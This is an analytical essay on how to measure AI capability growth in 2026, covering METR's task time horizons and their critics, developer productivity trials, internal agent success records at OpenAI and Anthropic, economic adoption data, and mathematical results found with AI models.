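Suppose a model succeeds on half of 60-minute tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. Then β is 0.86, and the curve gives a 14% chance of success on an eight-hour task. It predicts 99% success only on tasks of about 17 seconds or less, though METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the headline figure overstates the length of task a model can complete dependably.

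METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

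### From seven months to less than four

The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of that drop came from the change in tasks. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the growth between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different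 mix of difficulty.

Within weeks the larger set was almost too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at the January rate. The interval is wide because there were few tasks left that Opus 4.6 could not do. Cotra, who works at METR and had forecast slower progress, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

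In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months by this account, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

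A rough check gives a similar rate, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September means one doubling every four months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 2.4 months, and if it was at the top, the horizon fell. Estimating the pace therefore requires the whole series of models, not just two consecutive ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

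The update also included tasks that a program cannot easily check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the weakness to training. It says developers cannot automatically reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result.

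That is good evidence against applying the 3.6-month figure to all intellectual work. But "none useful" is a score of zero at one date, so it doesn't show whether models are improving at such tasks. Giving current models and the next few a test with partial credit would settle that.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

METR's critics say that its tasks are too tidy, and METR agrees that they are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the set.

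The task lengths also reflect how long the work takes a newcomer. When METR tried the method on repairs to its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor an hour may therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

If tests exaggerate task length by a constant factor, this changes the date at which models reach a given level but not the pace of progress. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold exaggeration shifts that date by about a year. If the gap between tests and real work keeps growing, however, the tests also overstate the pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap does keep growing.

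For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Human time correlates strongly with AI success on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite METR's finding of only a weak correlation for understanding videos, and a later study that found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model is nearly as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a two-hour one, its time horizon means very little.

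Another criticism is that METR timed too few people. On the longer tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left out the failures when it calculated task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths equally does not change the growth rate.

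ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that differs between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the horizons of recent models would be too low. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR reports, which is not what most critics argue.

Estimated times are a more serious problem because they are concentrated among the long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's measured horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or one doubling every 4.9 months. If the estimates were twice the true times, and this doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 but not GPT-4's, the corrected horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 160 minutes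 and the doubling time would be 5.8 months.

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the engineers underestimated how long the easier repairs would take, which would make older models look weaker than they were and growth look faster than it was. METR's exact growth rate is therefore much less certain than its finding that growth is rapid.

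Curve fitting can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every short task it failed, its estimated horizon would fall by about 25%. With no failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 models, and their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold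 increases and look the same on METR's chart.

### Does progress have a unit?

Lewis, writing in August 2026, extends this doubt to every measure of AI capability. The argument has three premises:

1. Words such as "exponential" and "slowing" compare the sizes of gains. They need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as degrees do for temperature.
2. Test scores establish which of two models is better, but not by how much. An index gets equal steps only by assuming that every test follows the same S-shaped curve.
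3. Some measurements, such as hours, do have equal steps. But ability need not rise in proportion to them.

Lewis concludes that "exponential" and "slowing" have no fixed meaning when applied to AI capability. Four hypothetical models, released a year apart, illustrate this. The bottom row is calculated from the time-horizon formula with β = 0.86.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Yearly gains |
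|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | Growing |
| Doublings since model 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Equal |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 64% | 77% | 86% | Shrinking |

An enthusiast can quote the first row and a sceptic the third, and both will be right about the same four models.

Lewis also shows that treating hours as a direct measure of ability leads to implausible conclusions. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. On that reading, the gain of 426 minutes would make one version update a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. The newsletter Understanding AI made a similar inference when it divided GPT-5's three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and called GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder".

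Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, the logarithm of task length tracks ability more closely than task length itself, and exponential growth in hours reflects steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found some support for this. They estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart.

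The second premise matters less for long comparisons than for short ones. Lewis accepts that a different S-shaped curve would leave the broad picture much the same, but could change which of two recent releases looks like the bigger step. Ho and colleagues' index correlates closely with the logarithm of METR's horizon (R² = 0.85). This correlation is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures summarise how many test tasks a model gets right.

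### Whether 2024 was a turning point

Both measures began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Lewis argues that a fault in the two scales could explain this. Test makers were then releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. METR's horizons began growing faster as models moved from its very short tasks to its longer ones. If the later tests separate models more sharply than the earlier ones, steady progress will look like an acceleration. Scores on WeirdML, a single test, rose steadily, which fits this explanation but also fits Epoch AI's, that developers had not trained their models for such tasks.

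Results from developers about a year behind the leaders could help show why progress appeared to speed up in 2024. If the scale is at fault, these developers' progress should appear to speed up when their models reach the level the leaders had reached in 2024, even if that happens later. If AI research as a whole sped up, their progress should speed up at about the same time as the leaders' did. The test would not be decisive, because developers who are behind may also adopt reasoning methods late.

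### Which claims survive

The third premise is true of ability in general, but many questions are narrower. "The 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every seven months" is a statement about hours. Its meaning is clear however hours relate to ability, provided that the speaker names the tasks, the people who set the times and the success rate. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over to AI needs that information.

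Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure. A dollar is worth the same at every level of ability, but the value of a gain depends on the job. Suppose a finished 40-hour job is worth $4,000, and each attempt costs $200 to run and $500 to check. A model with a 50% chance of success earns its user an average of $1,300 per attempt, and one with an 80% chance earns $2,500. The step from no model to the first is therefore worth $1,300, nearly the same as the $1,200 step from the first to the second. If checking costs $1,500 instead, the first step is worth only $300, while the second is still worth $1,200. Money therefore measures how useful a model is for a given purpose, and that value changes with wages and the cost of checking.

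Price measures are more reliable when the level of performance stays fixed. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 13-fold a year. This estimate does not depend on any unit of ability, because they held the score constant and measured the change in dollars.

Claims about dates also stay true when the vertical axis is stretched. If a rival's model matches the leader's score on the same test nine months later, the gap is still nine months. Claims about order stay true too, including the most basic one in the dispute, that the best models of 2026 can do more than those of 2023. But "twice as capable" depends on the scale, and so does "capability is growing exponentially" unless the speaker specifies the unit.

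METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

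The comparison uses points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. If the index still tracks the logarithm of task length, "twice as fast" would also mean that the time horizon now takes half as long to double. METR's figures for public models do not show this halving. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. However, METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and Anthropic may be improving faster than other developers.

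## Trials and usage records: what changes in real work

A model can score higher on an index, or reach a longer time horizon on METR's chart, without saving anyone any work. Real tasks don't have to be scorable by a program, so their instructions may be vague and some relevant facts may exist only in a colleague's memory. The person who needs the result judges it. Memorised answers help little because nobody has written down the answer yet.

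Records of real work are also harder to interpret than test scores, because people choose which tasks to give an AI and change their habits as it improves. Randomised trials deal best with the problem of task choice, so this section starts with them.

### Two trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best programming models of the time.

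Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They knew their code so well that describing a task to the AI, then checking and repairing its work, often took longer than doing the task themselves, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own test tasks.

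That result is sound evidence about 16 experts and the tools of early 2025, but it is now dated and doesn't cover newcomers to a project.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

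The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do some of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to join.

Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and saves 5% of the time on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 23%. If the developer withholds every task in the first group from the trial, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

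METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the method is now unreliable, and adds that many developers run AI agents on several tasks at once. A developer who supervises three one-hour tasks at the same time may log three hours for one hour of attention. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and finds effects of 5% to 25% depending on the context. One of its estimates is 20%, but it uses values deliberately chosen to favour AI, to test how much of the speed-up selection might obscure.

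METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that seems right, though nobody knows by how much. Some developers turned down paid work rather than give up the tools, which also suggests a speedup. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the developers in the first trial also liked their tools and were wrong about how much time they saved.

### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

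A trial measures how long work takes. Researchers can also ask the people responsible for a project whether they would accept what the AI produced, as METR did in a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025.

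Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would count as 50%.

Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' approval rates were 24 points lower than their test scores. Some changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others worked but did not meet the project's quality standards. Here SWE-bench's tests accepted too many changes, although they are known for rejecting correct solutions.

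METR had found the same thing on a smaller scale in 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from projects in the first developer trial. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use without changes.

A rejected change may still be useful, however. One that needs ten minutes of tidying counts as a failure in this study, but it might save its user an afternoon of work. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again.

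### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI gave six recent models research and analysis tasks drawn from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The same work produced both the 82% and the complete lack of successes, because a report with sound data and a poorly chosen main finding can earn most of the marks and still need rewriting before it can go out. Most of the models' faults were of this kind. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out what mattered. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, but the standard for contractors is apparently lower than the one for employees.

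The 17-point gap on one employer's tasks shows that models with about the same score on Epoch AI's index can differ a good deal at work. This is a problem for anyone who uses a capability index to predict how useful a model will be. One possible reason for the gap is that the index contains few tests of judgement and writing. Another is that OpenAI tunes its models more closely to the kinds of test it does contain. Tasks from a single employer are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

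Epoch AI graded the models at one date, so its results cannot show how fast the models are improving at such work. We need records that go back further to measure that, and the AI companies have them.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its coding agents finish tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures from November, which count only tasks completed without human help.

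| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The numbers in this table come from whatever tasks the researchers needed done that day, mostly in private code, and not from a benchmark, so familiarity with a public test can explain very little of the rise. If models had only been getting better at tests, the numbers should have stayed nearly flat.

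The success rate depends heavily on how OpenAI defines success, though. According to *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's first report on the subject, an AI classifier judges the outcomes, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't determine. If, for example, only 40 of every 100 tasks had a clear outcome and the agents succeeded on 46% of those, the success rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 18% to 78%.

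The classifier may also be too lenient, since Epoch AI found that models rate their own output above better human work. OpenAI's requirement of a known outcome should limit this problem. If the classifier was equally lenient in March and October, it would also raise the figures for both months, so leniency would explain little of the increase between them.

A change in what researchers delegate is the most serious threat to the comparison. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users. If researchers made only these two kinds of request, and monitoring grew from 10% of the total to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The September report lists monitoring among the categories that grew notably during the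 year.

But researchers who come to trust their agents also give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI says that requests for higher-level and longer tasks became more common. Sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect, though a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, and it updated its method for the November comparison. It could get a much clearer answer by giving October's agents a sample of requests saved from March.

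The agents also used more computing power. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agent use would have cost about $600 a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day by October. At the October rate, that would come to $600,000 a year per researcher, assuming 250 working days. Some of the increase in daily cost reflects a switch to more expensive models. Higher spending may therefore explain part of the rise in success, and a customer paying full price would have to consider whether the gain was worth the money.

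OpenAI's other evidence is mixed in quality. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Because the question was hypothetical and developers have misjudged the benefits of AI before, I am inclined to trust evidence of actual behaviour more.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

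### Naam's 33-fold gap

The writer Ramez Naam used these records to challenge the trends drawn from benchmarks. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons on METR's scale and compared them with the length of task at which agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

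Naam also reports that the best model available on 1 September had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. If both ratios use the same internal figure, 133 is four times as large as 33 only because it uses the world's best model. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it uses the models that OpenAI's staff were using.

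Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. Researchers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favour tidy problems over the messier problems of ordinary work.

Naam's article also takes up three objections:

- The capability index may be the wrong starting point. The conversion into hours relies on a relationship observed in earlier models, and METR itself distrusts its measurements above 16 hours.
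- Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could account for much of the 133, but not for the 33, which compares like with like.
- Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible.

The last objection is more serious than it may seem. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the request rests on a false assumption. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the time-horizon curve used earlier (β = 0.86), the 94% horizon is only a fifth of the 80% horizon. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however good it became. Test makers try to remove such tasks, and METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes.

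Another objection is that the two sets of estimates may measure the time of different kinds of people. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the company's code and METR's describe a skilled newcomer, this difference alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 2-fold to 7-fold.

The gap still matters in practice. A researcher who delegates an impossible task loses the time spent on it, and an employer cares how long the job would take its own staff. But the figure of 33 does not mean that benchmarks overstate ability 33-fold, because a fair comparison would also need the success rate of OpenAI's researchers on the same requests, which is unlikely to be 100%.

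### A gap in level and a gap in growth

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months, so work inside OpenAI would reach today's benchmark horizon in mid-2028. Progress itself would be slower than the benchmarks suggest only if the gap were widening.

Naam believes the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. EconoTimes' four success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below assumes that all tasks in a band have the same length, in the middle of the band (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and draws the time-horizon curve through each month's two success rates.

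| Implied horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figure for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and it has hardly changed since March. But the 50% horizon calculated from the same four numbers doubles every five months. The two rows differ because the October curve is flatter, meaning that success depended less on task length than in March. We would expect this if agents now fail more often for reasons unrelated to length, such as impossible requests.

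Neither row deserves much confidence, because both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Naam's conclusion about growth therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%. At 50%, the gap between OpenAI's records and METR's trend would have widened by about half in seven months, and changes in method or delegation could easily explain that increase.

Other evidence on growth is also inconclusive. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar pace on METR's messier and tidier tasks. In the study of code acceptance, the models' approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 20 points a year.

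Maintainers' judgments, Epoch AI's grading and OpenAI's own records all support a large gap in level, although they measure different things. A gap in growth is also possible, and a modest one is perhaps likely, but no published dataset can establish it. Growth in real work may be slow, but OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with no growth at all.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

One kind of real work matters more than others to the pace of progress, because AI that speeds up AI research could keep progress going without ever-larger budgets. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, and a little arithmetic shows why. If an activity takes up a share s of the work and becomes k times faster, then

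**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

If an engineer spent 40% of their time writing code and AI made that part eight times faster, they would finish the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. The work that AI cannot speed up would then take more than 90% of their time.

Surveying staff does not solve this problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of the company's employees. METR found the survey to be poor evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people estimate such effects badly.

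From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, with access to internal benchmark scores and to data on computing power and staffing. Based on that access, they estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed (range 1.3 to 3 times). AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks.

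Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's models were scored too low earlier or because they are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. The second explanation would also fit Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks.

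METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest version of the boom explanation. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. AI's help alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate if the pace has doubled, or to 1.24 times at the low end of METR's range for the acceleration. But agents also need computing power, and steady growth in training compute still supports the underlying pace, so neither figure measures how fast Anthropic would advance on a fixed budget.

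Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic's redactions extend to its estimates of algorithmic progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. In the finding's favour, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

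Public records offer a partial check on whether AI has sped up research. In August, METR (2026) examined how records had improved on seven well-known optimisation problems, including training a small language model as quickly as possible and building the strongest chess program. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, even where AI had contributed to the records. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities and of new mathematics, however, had clearly sped up. People working on the seven problems have far less computing power than Anthropic, and the easy improvements may be gone. Still, if AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, some sign of it should have appeared in these records.

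### Adoption, revenue and productivity

People have adopted AI tools much faster than the economy has changed. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of developers said they used AI tools every day, and Alphabet says AI now generates half the new code at Google.

Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers who renew their contracts presumably find the models useful, and they have no stake in benchmark scores.

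The acceleration in revenue is less informative than the level of revenue. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total revenue grows faster each year as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

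AI has barely changed measured productivity. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

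A sceptic can reasonably cite this as a sign that the models do less than their scores suggest. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the models available for most of those three years were much worse. The executives who used AI also used it little, and the average across all of them was an hour and a half a week.

Even a large effect on some tasks makes a small difference to a whole economy. If AI saves 20% of the time on tasks that make up 5% of all paid work, total productivity rises by 1%. Spread over three years, that gain is too small to distinguish reliably from normal variation in the statistics. Time saved also does not automatically turn into output. If engineers submit far more code, reviewing it takes up some of the time saved on writing it.

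The largest gains tend to come only after businesses reorganise. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1890s, but most just replaced the steam engine and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David showed that the big rise in productivity came only in the 1920s, once owners had built new factories where each machine had its own motor. Electric motors had worked well for decades by then, but a survey of factory owners in 1900 would have found little effect on productivity.

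## Forecasts and unsolved problems: results fixed in advance

Productivity statistics may take years to show an improvement in AI. Tests on unsolved problems and questions about the future show it sooner. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them when developers trained it. Developers cannot adjust the questions after seeing how the model did, though they can still choose which successes to announce.

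### Three results from 2026

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a square grid, gives only slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

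Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, names one person who ran the model and two who checked its proof. Nine outside mathematicians then verified, shortened and generalised the argument, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. Nobody had much reason to ask, because most experts thought Erdős was right.

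The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample and announced it in a casual post on X. His map of three-dimensional space has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no map can undo it.

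Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) date the announcement to 20 July in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They confirmed the result the same day with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, and they credit another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Anyone can check the map in minutes, but finding it is harder because a general map of its degree has 360 coefficients to adjust, and more than 1,300 terms of the determinant have to vanish at once. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, therefore thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

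The third result concerns two standard problems in computing. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), it must find the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, and computer scientists had built a large theory on the assumption that nobody could lower those exponents. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The result matters to theory but has almost no practical effect, since the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers.

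An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. In one session of 16 million output tokens, with no human input, the model instead found an algorithm that refuted the assumption behind them. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm and worked out further consequences. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a program similar to Isabelle. The two researchers had tried related approaches without success, so lack of human attention does not fully explain this result.

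Three refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, another foundation of complexity theory, followed within weeks. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites OpenAI's, dated 17 October, Claude's, dated 26 October, and an elementary one that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found while working with Claude. Mathematicians announced a separate proof, made without AI, on the same day.

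### What the successes rule out and leave open

These results show that memorised answers cannot fully explain AI's progress. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the Jacobian conjecture after the counterexample had appeared. Claude still insisted that the problem was open.

Memorised methods helped. The unit distance proof combines known tools from algebraic number theory, and the 3SUM algorithm modifies one from 1982. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). But human mathematicians also work with published tools, and many had tried the unit distance problem.

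The kind of result also matters. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. The Jacobian and 3SUM results are also constructions, so they can be read the same way, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't.

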